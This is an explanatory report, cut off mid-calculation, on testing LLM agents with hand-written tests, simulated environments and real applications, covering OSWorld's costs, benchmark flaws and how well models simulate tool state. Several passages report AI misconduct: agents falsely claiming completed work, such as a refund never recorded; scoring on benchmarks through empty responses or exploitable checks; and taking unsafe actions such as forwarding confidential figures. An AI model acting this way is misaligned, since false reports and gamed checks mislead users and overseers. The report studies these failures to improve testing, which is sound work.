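# Testing LLM agents automatically on real applications, compared with simulated environments and hand-written tests

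## What it takes to test an LLM agent

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that uses software tools in a loop to carry out a request. The user asks in plain language for something such as a reply to an email or a completed web form. The model picks an action, such as searching the inbox or clicking the mouse, and a program performs it and returns the result. The model then picks the next action, and this repeats until the model stops and reports back. The software that runs the model, gives it tools and records the run is called the harness. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, points out that any test measures the model and the harness together.

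LLM agents send mail, edit files and place orders for their users, so someone has to check that they do it correctly. Most tests are written by hand, run in a simulated environment, or both. Since 2025, some systems have generated the test, prepared a real application, run the agent and judged the result with little human work.

An agent's environment is everything it acts on: applications, files, accounts, data and other people. The state is what the environment contains at one moment, for example which emails exist and their text. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, models the environment as a partially observable Markov decision process. An action *a* in state *s* leads to a new state *s′* with probability P(*s′* | *s*, *a*), and the agent receives an observation *o*, such as a screenshot or a tool's reply,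 with probability O(*o* | *s*, *a*). The agent chooses its next action with probability π(*a* | *h*), where *h* is the history of what it has observed and done. The trajectory is the record of what the agent saw, said and did during one run.

In this formalism, the agent sees only observations, never the state *s*. A page that confirms an order is an observation, while the order's record in the shop's database is part of the state. This distinction matters to a tester because the page can confirm an order that the database doesn't contain.

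### Why ordinary software tests do not carry over

A conventional test runs a program on a fixed input and compares the output with a known answer. Tools such as Selenium and Playwright do this for websites, with scripts that click particular buttons in a fixed order. This works because the same input should always produce the same output, and the programmer knows that output in advance. An agent may respond to the same input in different ways, and the programmer doesn't know in advance what it will output.

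Users make free-form requests. They can phrase the same request in many ways, and they leave most of their expectations unsaid. For example, a user who asks for a reply to a colleague won't add that it should contain no placeholder text, but would count a placeholder as a fault. *SpecOps* (Ahmed, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an automated testing system, says a test should check the unsaid expectations that matter without over-specifying them. The request also has to contain whatever the agent needs. Anthropic describes an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, which found that a task could ask for a script without naming a file path while the checks assumed a particular one. An agent could then fail through no fault of its own.

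An agent can usually reach its goal by many valid paths. To find an email from David, it can use the search bar or scroll down the inbox, and a check that expects a search will wrongly fail an agent that scrolled. Anthropic found checks on the exact sequence of tool calls too rigid, because agents regularly took valid routes that the designers had not foreseen. Even a check on the result can be too narrow. Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking problem in τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, after it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better outcome.

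The same agent also behaves differently from one run to the next. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models 19 tasks involving things such as calendars and email, and ran each task ten times. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the model. Similarity between runs, where 1 means identical, averaged 0.87 for the sequence of tools used and 0.69 for the arguments passed to them. The final messages matched word for word less than 5% of the time.

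Much of this variation is harmless. Yagubyan found no significant relation between variation in arguments and correctness. However, runs were correct 90% of the time when the tool sequence stayed the same, but 61% when it varied. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) calls taking similar paths on repeated attempts *trajectory consistency*, and always succeeding or always failing *outcome consistency*.

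Users care most about outcome consistency, and models newer than Yagubyan's still lack it. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran five agents five times on each of 50 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. The share of tasks that moved between pass, partial credit and fail ranged from 18% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. This share is also unstable, since another set of repeats with the same Sonnet configuration, on 87 tasks, gave 25%. Still, a single pass is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. If an agent succeeds in 75% of runs and the runs are independent, it will pass at least one of three attempts about 98% of the time, but all three only 42% of the time.

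Finally, the agent's own report may be false. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) uses the term *false success* for runs in which the agent claims to have completed the task but the state shows otherwise. In one example, an airline agent tells a customer that it has refunded $686 to their card, but the database has no record of the refund. Advani examined 9,876 customer-service runs by eight model families. Among the failed runs, 45% in the airline domain and 47% in retail were false successes, compared with 3% in telecom. The telecom rate may be lower because a simulated user there could check the state independently, but one such domain is not enough to establish this.

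Sediqin and colleagues found the same problem in more recent models by rerunning the benchmark's grader on the saved output and comparing the result with the agent's closing message. On 97 tasks, the number of confirmed false claims of completion ranged from 17 for Claude Opus 5 to 55 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. About half of Sonnet's were mild overstatements with no concrete defect behind them. They stress that a confirmed case shows that the agent's report was false, not that the agent knew it was. This distinction hardly matters for testing, because the tester has to check the environment either way.

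### The four parts of a test

A test of an agent consists of a task, a starting state, a run and an oracle. The task is the request the agent receives. The starting state is what the environment contains when the agent begins. The run is one attempt at the task, and it produces a trajectory and a final state. The oracle is the rule, script or judge that decides whether the run passed.

Ahmed and colleagues use an example to show what each part involves. The agent under test is ProxyAI, a commercial web-based agent. "Agent under test" means the agent whose behaviour the tester wants to check, not any agent that does the testing. The task is to reply to David's email from yesterday with the Q3 projections.

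That request can only be tested if the inbox holds a message from David that arrived the day before. In the example, David Peterson writes to John on 12 May 2025 and asks for an update on the projections. The first draft of the test created only this message. A review step then revealed that the projections did not exist anywhere, so the agent had nothing to send. An honest agent would have failed that version of the test, while an agent that made up numbers might have passed. The corrected test also creates projection data.

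To run the test, the tester opens the agent, enters the request and records what happens. ProxyAI works through a screen, so much of the evidence is screen captures. For an agent that calls tools through code, a log of the calls and replies would serve as evidence instead.

The oracle is where the example becomes interesting. An obvious rule would be to look in the sent folder for a reply in David's thread that contains the projections. The reply was there and so were the projections, so the run would have passed. But the agent had signed the email "[your name]". Ahmed and colleagues used an LLM judge, that is, a language model that serves as the oracle, and it reported the placeholder as a bug. (Their paper gives the missing name as David, which seems to be a slip: David wrote the original message, and its greeting is to John. Expected answers need checking too.)

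An oracle can also be an ordinary program. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has a function for each task that takes the agent's answer and the state before and after the run, and returns true or false. Such a function always gives the same result for the same inputs, but it would catch the placeholder only if its programmer had anticipated placeholders.

The email example is an end-to-end test, which covers the whole agent, from the user's request to the final state of the environment. A component test checks one part or one behaviour, such as whether the agent opens David's message before it starts to write. Some component tests replace the model with scripted answers. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (2026), Mullen and Gunderman, two Google engineers, argue for small tests of single behaviours. They describe developers who watch an end-to-end score move by a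 few percentage points without knowing why. One of their examples asks an agent about the weather and checks only that it searched the web instead of answering from memory. Such a test is quick and shows where the fault is, but it cannot establish that the right email reached the right person. They regard the two kinds of test as complementary.

### Who writes the test, and where it runs

Critics of existing agent tests often treat two separate problems as one. Ahmed and colleagues, for instance, object both that people have to write the tests by hand and that the tests run in simulation. But a handwritten test can run on a real website, and a program can generate tests for a simulated inbox.

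A person or a program can write the test, or they can share the work, as when people design the tasks and a model fills the mailbox with plausible messages. There are four main places to run the test, and the email test could use any of them.

- In an emulated environment, a language model writes the responses that tools would have given. The agent searches for David's email, and another model makes one up.
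- A programmed sandbox is an isolated environment that the tester can reset, with mock code or self-hosted copies of applications inside it. The inbox might be a data structure in a Python program.
- A real application is the software that users actually use, which the tester runs on a prepared machine or account. David's message would sit in an ordinary mail program.
- A live service is a real application that a third party runs on its production servers, such as a shop's public website.

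Six systems recur in this literature. ToolEmu, as Debenedetti and colleagues describe it, uses language models both to simulate the tool calls and to score the agent. AgentDojo, their own benchmark, represents mailboxes and bank accounts as objects in code. *The Agent Company* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) builds an imaginary software firm out of self-hosted web applications. *OSWORLD* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) runs desktop programs such as LibreOffice and Thunderbird in a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software that can return to a saved state. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sends agents to public websites and blocks the final request that would place an order or submit a form. The sixth, SpecOps, is the system behind the email example.

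| System | Who writes the test | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| ToolEmu | A program, by Ahmed and colleagues' classification | Emulated environment |
| AgentDojo | People, with some model-written data | Programmed sandbox (mock code) |
| TheAgentCompany | People | Programmed sandbox (self-hosted web applications) |
| OSWorld | People | Real applications in a resettable virtual machine |
| ClawBench | People | Live services (144 websites) |
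| SpecOps | A program, from a list of features that people helped to choose | Real applications, including a Gmail account |

The table suggests that realism and automation do not necessarily go together. ClawBench is among the more realistic but depends on people, who wrote its 153 tasks and completed each one to provide a reference. ToolEmu needs much less human work but uses no real software. Of the six, only SpecOps combines program-written tests with real applications.

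Other authors would fill in the last column differently, because they disagree about what "real" means. Xie and colleagues call OSWorld a "real computer environment", and Ahmed and colleagues, in their comparison of earlier work, also credit it with real-world applications. Zhang and colleagues, in their own comparison, class it as "Sandbox (VM)". Xie and colleagues mean that the software is real, since the virtual machine runs the same LibreOffice that people use. Zhang and colleagues care about features of production websites, such as pages that change, login steps and defences against bots, most of which an isolated machine lacks.

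Here "real" describes the software, whether or not the tester can isolate and reset it, so OSWorld counts as using real applications even though it runs in a virtual machine. Some cases are less clear. TheAgentCompany runs a GitLab server, a product that companies use, and Ahmed and colleagues credit the benchmark with using real applications, with the note "Open source apps only". This report groups it with programmed sandboxes because it hosts open-source alternatives to services such as Google Drive and Slack, fills them with mock data, and uses language models to play the coworkers. SpecOps is also a borderline case, because its email tests use the live Gmail service on Google's production servers, but through an account prepared for the tests.

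## Why hand-written tests take so much work

Four of the six systems in the table above rely on people to write their tests. OSWorld is easy to examine closely because each of its tasks is a short file that anyone can download and read.

### One OSWorld task, piece by piece

In one OSWorld task, the agent has to copy the data in cell B6 of an open LibreOffice Calc spreadsheet and search for it in Chrome. Someone had to write the instruction, a script that sets the starting state, and a script that checks the result.

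In a later, corrected version of the task, the setup script has five steps. It downloads the spreadsheet into a freshly reset virtual machine, starts Chrome with a debugging port open, forwards that port so that a program outside the machine can connect, opens three browser tabs, and opens the spreadsheet. The tabs, which include Wikipedia and a page of PyTorch tutorials, are unrelated to the task. They are there because Xie and colleagues wanted tasks to begin in the middle of someone's work. Their 369 tasks have 302 different starting states. The debugging port is there only so that the checking script can find out what Chrome is showing, so whoever writes the setup must already know how the check will work.

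Setup scripts also need trial runs. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (XLANG Lab, 2025), which describes a large round of repairs to OSWorld, gives the example of a task that asks the agent to insert a screenshot at the cursor. The script puts the cursor on the ninth line by pressing the down key eight times, which works only if the word processor has finished loading. If it hasn't, the agent starts from a state the task's author didn't intend.

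The instruction is the shortest part of a test, but someone has to find it. The request about cell B6 comes from a question on Super User, a help forum. Xie and colleagues searched forums, tutorials and videos for things people really want to do, and two other authors then checked each candidate for feasibility and ambiguity. They found few examples online that involved several applications, so they made up many of those themselves. Thirty of the tasks are deliberately impossible, for example because the requested feature doesn't exist. Whoever writes such a task has to be sure there is no workaround.

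The checking script reads the address of the active Chrome tab and compares it with a pattern. The run passes if the address is a Google search for "nereida", the expected content of B6. The instruction doesn't specify a search engine, but the pattern accepts only google.com, so an agent that used Bing would fail. An agent that then opened the first search result would also fail, because the active tab would no longer show the search.

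Many checks require more knowledge of the software than this one. For the VS Code editor, Xie and colleagues wrote an extension that reads the editor's internal settings. For the mail program Thunderbird, they used a tool that decrypts stored account details. Where a task asks for a new email, the script reads the unsent text in the compose window. Some scripts have to finish the agent's work before they can check it. The UK AI Security Institute, which adapted OSWorld to its own testing software, describes a "post-config" phase for this, between setup and evaluation. When a task asks for more contrast in a photo, this phase exports the image from the editor. The check then tests whether the contrast has increased and whether the picture's structure is still similar enough, using a threshold that someone had to choose. OSWorld needed 134 checking functions in all.

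### What the work costs, and what it buys

Nine computer science students spent about 1,800 hours over more than three months on OSWorld's 369 tasks, or about 4.9 hours per task. OSWorld estimates that the setup took about one hour per task, and that writing and testing the check took about two. Finding the tasks took about 400 hours in total, and double-checking them took another 400. Before double-checking, tasks that span several applications took about 7.4 hours each (750 hours for 101 tasks), compared with 2.4 hours for tasks in a single application (650 hours for 268).

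TheAgentCompany took more work. Xu, Song and colleagues report that 20 people spent about 3,000 hours on 175 tasks, or about 17 hours per task. This average probably overstates the time needed to add one more task. They mention that some of the more complex tasks took over ten hours each, which suggests that a typical task took less than 17. The total presumably also includes work on the shared environment, such as the company's servers, documents and simulated coworkers.

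Each task in TheAgentCompany has several checkpoints, and the author must decide how many points each one is worth. The partial score for a task is

S = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × F,

where F is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. An agent that earns four of five points therefore scores 0.4, not 0.8. Before a task could enter the benchmark, its author had to supply screenshots proving that the check worked and that a correct run could earn full marks. The lead authors reviewed the code, and someone who had not written the tasks went through all the point values again.

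In *CAP*, a benchmark of tasks that span several websites, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that the work of writing task-specific checks grows in proportion to the number of tasks. Templates can reduce this work. Xie and colleagues count 812 tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of self-hosted websites, which are made from 241 templates and need only five checking functions. But tasks from the same template differ only in the values that fill it, so they are less varied than tasks written individually.

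Longer tasks take even more work to prepare. *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) presents 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes for the original OSWorld. Each task has 27 checkpoints on average. Two people who did not write the task also complete it from start to finish, which takes over three hours of combined work for a typical task. The developers tried to save labour by having a language model propose tasks, but the proposals had unrealistic input files, strung unrelated operations together, and overlooked valid solutions in ways that left the scoring open to exploitation. The developers then used the model only as a source of ideas, and a small group of trained annotators produced about 90% of the final tasks. A coding agent does write the first set of unit tests for each task. Fully automated testing is far cheaper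 per test (Ahmed and colleagues report under $0.73 for SpecOps).

Writing tests by hand does have benefits. If a person has completed a task, as with every task in ClawBench, the tester knows it is possible and can more safely blame the agent for a failure. A hand-written check also fixes the expected result before any agent runs, so nobody can adjust the standard to suit a particular agent. But these checks only work for tasks where a program can recognise success. Xu, Song and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are on the more straightforward side for this reason, and that they left out creative work such as brainstorming new product ideas.

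The other benefit is that developers can rank agents and follow progress over time, because every agent gets the same request, starting state and check. The best agent in the original OSWorld study in 2024 completed 12.24% of the tasks. In July 2025 the best system reached 60.76% on the corrected version, OSWorld-Verified, and by June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5%. People scored 72.36% in the original study, but they were students who had not used the software before, and they worked on the uncorrected tasks. The comparison therefore doesn't show that agents now use computers better than people do. On OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.8 completed only 20.6% of the tasks.

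### How hand-written tests go wrong

Xie and colleagues spent over 400 hours on four rounds of checks before they released OSWorld. Fifteen months later, XLANG Lab had still collected about 300 reported problems, and a team of about ten people spent roughly two months fixing them. If they worked half time, the repairs took about 1,600 hours, nearly as many as the original tasks took. XLANG Lab concluded that "providing reliable rewards consumes more human resources than we imagined".

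Many of the problems were checks that rejected valid solutions. One task is to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document. An agent can reasonably change the spacing of the empty line between them or leave it alone, but the check accepted only one of these. Another task is to join two CSV files (plain-text tables), with no instructions for the second header row. XLANG Lab had also marked a request to customise the VS Code background as impossible, but agents later did it with an extension.

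XLANG Lab's main remedy was to accept more outcomes. The check for one slide-formatting task, for instance, now passes a result that matches either of two reference presentations. Other checks now ignore small differences in colour or in how an image looks. These looser comparisons presumably let some wrong results through as well.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, later reviewed a corrected version of OSWorld and still found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks. One reviewer examined every task, a second examined a random sample, and the published percentages reflect how often the two agreed. Some checks were too strict. For example, one task asks for rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the agent fails unless it also sets both times to noon, which isn't in the instruction. Other checks were too lax. One task asks the agent to zoom out a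 little because a spreadsheet's cells are too big, but the check tests only whether the zoom level has gone down, so an agent could shrink the sheet to an unreadable 10% and pass. In another task, the reference answer of 24.93 seems to be wrong, as Epoch AI calculated 25.27.

Ambiguity is harder to count. One instruction is to align "the first textbox" on three slides, which could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it. On two of the slides, the box also belongs to a group. One of Epoch AI's reviewers considered the instruction fatally ambiguous, while the other thought one interpretation was the best guess, and that was the intended one. Some ambiguity is realistic because real users also give vague instructions, but an agent that makes a reasonable wrong guess here fails a test meant to measure how well it uses a computer.

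An error rate of 10% in the tests mattered less when the best agent completed 12% of the tasks. Now that 83.5% are completed, faulty tests could account for a good part of the remaining 16.5%. They could also inflate the score, since lax checks pass runs that should fail. Repairing the tests also changes what the score measures. According to Epoch AI, the July 2025 release altered most of OSWorld's instructions and checks, and about 10% of the instructions have changed since. Some of the apparent progress between 2024 and 2026 may come from better tests instead of better agents, although this is unlikely to explain most of the rise from 12% to over 80%.

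Benchmarks other than OSWorld have these faults too. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) give two conditions for a sound test. *Task validity* means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability the test is meant to measure. *Outcome validity* means that the check passes if and only if the agent has completed the task. They applied a checklist based on these conditions to ten popular benchmarks and found flaws in task validity in seven and flaws in outcome validity in seven.

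Their most striking example is τ-bench, the predecessor of the customer-service benchmark mentioned earlier. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as a request to change a non-refundable ticket. The correct response is to refuse, which leaves the booking records unchanged. An agent that returned empty responses also left them unchanged, and it passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o. OSWorld has a milder form of the same weakness. It gives full marks for declaring an impossible task impossible, so an agent that declared every task impossible would have scored about 8% on the original version (30 of 369 tasks), more than most of the models tested in 2024.

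Zhu and colleagues found other errors that raised scores. KernelBench, which tests whether agents can write fast code for graphics processors, overestimated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points because its automatically generated test inputs missed too many cases. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without completing any of them.

Two audits from 2026 suggest that such faults persist, though neither gives a reliable error rate for any one benchmark. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures, and concluded that checks wrongly fail correct runs at a "material rate". It examined only 23 to 57 runs from each benchmark, so each benchmark's error rate is very uncertain. It left out runs scored as passes, so it does not show how often checks accept bad work.

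*Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) looked for mismatches between what benchmark tools are meant to do and what their code does, and confirmed eight. The worst was in MedAgentBench, a benchmark of clinical tasks. One of its tools reports that it has written to a patient's record when it has written nothing, and the grader accepts that report as its evidence, so an agent could pass without changing the record. The effect on scores is less clear. Replaying ten reference solutions affected by two of the other defects changed no verdicts, but five of the ten verdicts could not have changed. The paper does not link any defect to a particular published score.

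A fixed rule always gives the same verdict on the same result, but that verdict can be wrong every time, as when a rule rejects Bing searches. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) uses "reliability" to mean agreement between raters. By that definition, the reliability of a single fixed rule is undefined, because the benchmark has no second rater. This applies to three of the four benchmarks in the paper's analysis. An audit can provide a second opinion, but only on the tasks or runs it examines.

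### Why browser scripts do not remove the labour

Selenium and Playwright, which developers already use to automate much of their website testing, can do some of this work. OSWorld's checks for Chrome mostly use Playwright, which connects to the browser through the debugging port from the setup script. Playwright can fetch the address of the active tab, but a person still had to decide that the address was what to check and which addresses should count as a success.

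Ahmed and colleagues go further and call these tools "categorically unsuitable" for testing agents, because they need a fixed workflow scripted in advance. That seems too strong for checking results, given that OSWorld uses Playwright, but it is more convincing for running the test. In an ordinary website test, the script clicks the buttons as a user would. When an agent is under test, the agent does the clicking, and the script can only enter the request and wait. The agent may then ask a question, work for ten minutes, or stop with an error message that nobody has seen before. A programmer can write a branch for each case, but that adds work and covers only the cases the programmer thought of.

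Having a language model write the script does not solve this. Ahmed and colleagues describe a test of Open Interpreter, an agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes requests through the command line. The task was to back up a folder. Open Interpreter looked in the user's home directory instead of the current one and reported that the folder did not exist. The test should have caught this bug, but the model-written script could not handle an error at that point and crashed, so the bug went unreported. This is a single example, which they chose to motivate their own system, but any script fixed in advance has the same weakness.

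Browser scripts can also tie a test to the layout of a page. In one OSWorld task, the agent must find the cheapest hotel in New York on TripAdvisor. Epoch AI found that the task's check looks for elements at exact positions in the page's code, so if TripAdvisor rearranges the page, no agent can pass. About 10% of OSWorld's tasks depend on live websites, and XLANG Lab had to repair several after sites changed or began to block automated visitors.

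Finally, Selenium and Playwright work only in browsers, while many agents run on the command line or change files on the user's computer. Even for an agent that works entirely in a browser, they leave most of the test to a person. In the email example, a Playwright script could open the sent folder and find the reply to David. But someone would still have to put the Q3 projections where the agent could find them, and think to check the signature for a placeholder.

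## How simulated environments work and where they fail

In a simulation, the tester can supply the missing Q3 projections by writing a sentence saying that they exist, or by adding a few lines to a data file, without setting up a mail account. But the result is meaningful only if the simulation behaves enough like a mail program.

At each step, a simulator starts from a state *s* and receives the agent's action *a*. It has to produce an observation *o* for the agent and the next state *s′*:

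(*s*, *a*) → (*o*, *s′*)

If the agent sends David a reply, *o* is a message such as "Email sent", and *s′* is the same mailbox with one more item in the sent folder. The agent sees only *o*, but its next action applies to *s′*, and an outcome oracle usually checks the last *s′* of the run. A simulator that gets *o* right and *s′* wrong therefore makes the test unreliable, even though the response looks correct to the agent.

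### A model or a program in place of the application

In an emulated environment, a second language model simulates the tools that the agent calls. The harness intercepts each call before it reaches any software, sends it to this model with the tool's description and the history of the run, and passes the model's answer to the agent as if it came from the tool. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) includes an example of the instructions such a model receives. The model must first check that the tool exists and that the call has its required arguments, and return an error if not. Otherwise it should make up a result with "concrete, specific data". If the agent opens David's email ten steps after finding it, there is no mailbox to retrieve it from, so the model has to check the history for what it made up earlier and stay consistent with it.

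ToolEmu introduced this approach in 2023 to look for dangerous mistakes by agents whose instructions left something out. Its developers, Ruan, Dong and colleagues, had people review the results and concluded that 68.8% of the failures it reported would also be failures in the real world. The rest were false alarms, which could come from the emulator or the language model that judged the runs. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the figure is mainly of historical interest.

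Strands Agents' *ToolSimulator*, a 2026 product, lets a developer simulate a tool by writing its name, arguments and a one-line description. The developer can leave the function itself empty. An optional sentence sets the starting state, such as flights from Seattle to New York at 8am, 12pm and 6pm for $180 to $420. Tools that share a database get a common label, so that if the agent books a flight with one tool, another tool should show the booking. ToolSimulator checks that each reply has the right fields and data types, but this would not catch a well-formed reply about a flight that doesn't exist. In the product's own example, the tester inspects the state after the run by reading a list of previous calls, so a person or a model still has to infer what the flight database would now contain.

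*Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026), a paper from PayPal, describes a simulator that keeps a more explicit record. Each test has a scenario that lists the facts of the case, such as a customer's balance. One model plays the tools. After each step, a second model reads the whole run and writes out what the database should now contain, and the first model must answer from this record.

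In a programmed sandbox, ordinary code holds the state and computes each response. AgentDojo's simulated office is a Python object that contains an inbox, a calendar and a cloud drive. The tool that reads the calendar is a function that goes through the calendar object and returns the matching appointments. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, do the same with a shop's records: 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, which an agent can read or change through 15 tools. If an agent tries to use a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, the code returns "Error: payment not found". The same call on the same records always gives the same result, and at the end the oracle compares the records with the expected ones. (A language model does play the customer. Simulated users have problems of their own, which bear on the sim-to-real gap, the difference between scores in simulation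 and in real use.)

The survey by Li and colleagues calls these two approaches neural and symbolic. They can overlap, because a language model can also write the code. *MCP-Persona* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) recorded how real services, such as the workplace app Lark, replied to valid calls written by people and broken calls generated by a model. A model then used the recordings to write a Python imitation of each tool. The result counts as a programmed sandbox, because only code answers the agent during a test.

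### Why testers simulate

The most obvious reason to use a simulation is that mistakes in it harm no one outside it. *ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) imitates Slack and four Google services, and gives agents tasks in which they could do damage, for example by forwarding confidential figures to an outsider or deleting protected emails. Unsafe action rates ranged from 7% to 33%, even when the agents had extra guidance that included explicit safety rules.

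Testers can also create situations that rarely occur in real use. *C-World* (2026) describes an emulator that can produce periodic timeouts or expired logins on request. *ClawEnvKit* (2026), a system that generates sandboxes automatically, makes 25% of calls fail with a "too many requests" or "server error" code. On a real service, a tester would have to wait for such failures to occur. This control is valuable because environment reliability was the dominant factor in whether agents succeeded across thousands of simulated scenarios in *Faithful Simulation of User–Agent–Environment Interactions for Scalable LLM Agent Evaluation*.

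Simulated environments are also easy to reset. Each of the five services in *ClawsBench* keeps its data in a small database, which the harness saves before a task and can restore exactly. Ten runs can start from identical mailboxes, so the tester can rule out the starting mailbox as the cause of any difference in results.

Running an agent under identical conditions takes care, even when the whole environment is code. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) took 71 recorded failures from AppWorld, a programmed sandbox of everyday apps, and ran the agent's recorded code again in fresh copies. With the declared settings, including the random seed, only 42 runs gave the same printed output, database changes and verdict. When Liu and Lu also reset the random number generator before every interaction, 68 did. Of the 29 original mismatches, 25 came from the expiry details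 of login tokens and were harmless in these replays. In the other four, the contents of the database differed, although the verdict was the same. Even the token differences might matter in a live test, because an agent that sees a different reply may act differently.

An emulator offers much weaker guarantees because a language model can answer the same call differently each time. Scores also depend on which models simulate the tools and judge the results. When Chuang and colleagues tried three combinations of these models, the success rate of the same GPT-5 agent ranged from 76% to 87%. The five agents in this comparison ranked in the same order under all three combinations, so a developer could still use the emulator to choose between them. But a single success rate, such as 86% for GPT-5, partly reflects the emulator and the judge.

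Emulators are popular anyway because sandboxes take so long to program. Chuang and colleagues point out that AppWorld took about 100,000 lines of code, 1,800 unit tests and 14 months. An emulator needs only descriptions of the tools, so it can even simulate tools that nobody has built yet. But people still have to write the scenarios carefully, as they do with hand-written tests. When Chuang and colleagues deleted facts from their scenarios, the model simulating the tools made up more and more of its answers. They conclude that the "meticulous effort" they put into the scenarios is essential.

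### Can a language model keep track of the state?

*Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (2024) tested how well language models could simulate text games. The best model predicted non-trivial changes of state with 59.9% accuracy. In *RLVR-World* (2025), reinforcement learning improved on ordinary fine-tuning for the same task by 34.7 percentage points where the state should stay the same, but by only 8.9 points where it should change.

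*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence. It uses small programs that imitate systems such as fund management or phone authentication. An agent called the programs' tools, and the researchers recorded the true response and next state after each call. They chose 400 samples from these records, covering 167 environments. In 100 samples, the state should not change because the call either fails or only reads data. In the other 300, between 1 and 12 recorded items should change.

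For each sample, a language model received the full state *s*, the tool call *a*, and the code of the tool. It had to predict the response, *ô*, and list the changes to the state. The researchers applied those changes to *s* to obtain the predicted next state, *ŝ′*, and scored the two predictions separately:

- *Feedback Match* is 1 if *ô* is exactly equal to the true response *o*, and 0 otherwise.
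- *Config Match* is 1 if *ŝ′* is exactly equal to the true next state *s′*, and 0 otherwise.

The table gives the results for all seven models. The last column comes from a supplementary run in which the models could reason before they answered.

| Model | Config Match, state should not change | Config Match, state should change | Feedback Match, state should change | Config Match, state should change, with reasoning |
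|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 10.0% | 68.7% | 19.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 100% | 23.0% | 64.3% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 22.7% | 75.7% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 22.7% | 72.7% | 24.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 17.3% | 12.0% | 19.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 99% | 22.7% | 21.3% | 22.3% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 21.3% | 81.7% | 22.0% |

The models got the state right in 99–100% of cases where nothing should change, but in only 10–23% of cases where something should. The high figure is weak evidence of accuracy, because a model that always predicted "no change" would score 100% on those samples. Some models did predict "no change" on calls with many changes.

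Accuracy depends heavily on how much has to change. The models got the state right 36–72% of the time with one change, but only 0–4% of the time with five. Liu and colleagues call this the "state-change cliff", although accuracy doesn't fall steadily. For five models, it rose back to 31–50% at seven changes, mostly because those samples included repetitive operations, such as marking a property unavailable on several consecutive dates.

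In one of the five-change samples, the call checks a one-time password, and the program has to mark the user as verified, record the time, update the attempt, mark the password as used, and update the session. Six of the seven models returned exactly the right response, but none produced the right state. Three of them updated the attempt, the password and the session but did not mark the user as verified. GPT-5.4, the only model with the wrong response, predicted no changes. Across the harder samples, the models were especially likely to omit new records that a call creates as a side effect, such as a log entry. They did so in 68–79% of the failures where the call should have created such a record.

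Models also rejected valid calls by inventing rules. When one call submitted three valid wildlife observations, three models rejected them for an "invalid latitude", although the latitudes were ordinary. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected them as duplicates made within a minute of each other, although they were more than 11 days apart. Wang and colleagues found the same tendency when they compared simulated tools with 50 recorded calls to Lark, half of them successful. Tools simulated from documentation alone agreed with the real service about whether a call succeeded in 58% of cases, little better than chance, and rejected 13 of the 25 valid calls. Tools with code based on recorded calls agreed in 94% of cases.

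### Why a silent error is the worst kind

If a simulator wrongly rejects a valid call, the error message appears in the trajectory, so a tester who investigates the failure can find it. But if the simulator returns a correct response while its underlying state is wrong, the response gives no sign of the error.

Suppose the agent replies to David, and the simulator returns "Email sent" but adds nothing to the sent folder. An oracle that checks the folder will fail an agent that did everything right. A careful agent might also check the folder, find the email missing, and send it again, so the tester would see it sending duplicates. If the agent instead replies to the wrong David but the simulator records the right one as the recipient, the run passes despite the agent's mistake. A tester could catch Advani's false successes, where the agent's report was wrong, by checking the state, but that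 check is unreliable when the simulator gets the state itself wrong.

Such errors were common in *EnvSimBench*. For DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at least half of the wrong states on samples with three or more changes came with exactly the right response. With five changes, the share was between 73% and 90%. The share was much lower for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7, and Liu and colleagues suggest that these two may be safer simulators because their errors are easier to notice. That argument seems weak because Claude's responses often failed to match only because they left out the outer structure of the reply, even when its state was correct. On calls that should fail, its state was right 100% of the time but its response matched only 15% of the time, so a mismatch is poor evidence of a wrong state. In a real test, the tester would also have no true response to compare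 with.

These errors carry over to later steps. Suppose the agent needs three state-changing calls to answer David: create a draft, attach the projections, and send it. Let *p* be the probability that the simulator gets the next state exactly right at each step. If the steps are independent, the probability that all three states are right is *p*³.

- With *p* = 0.23, the best average in *EnvSimBench*, *p*³ is about 0.01.
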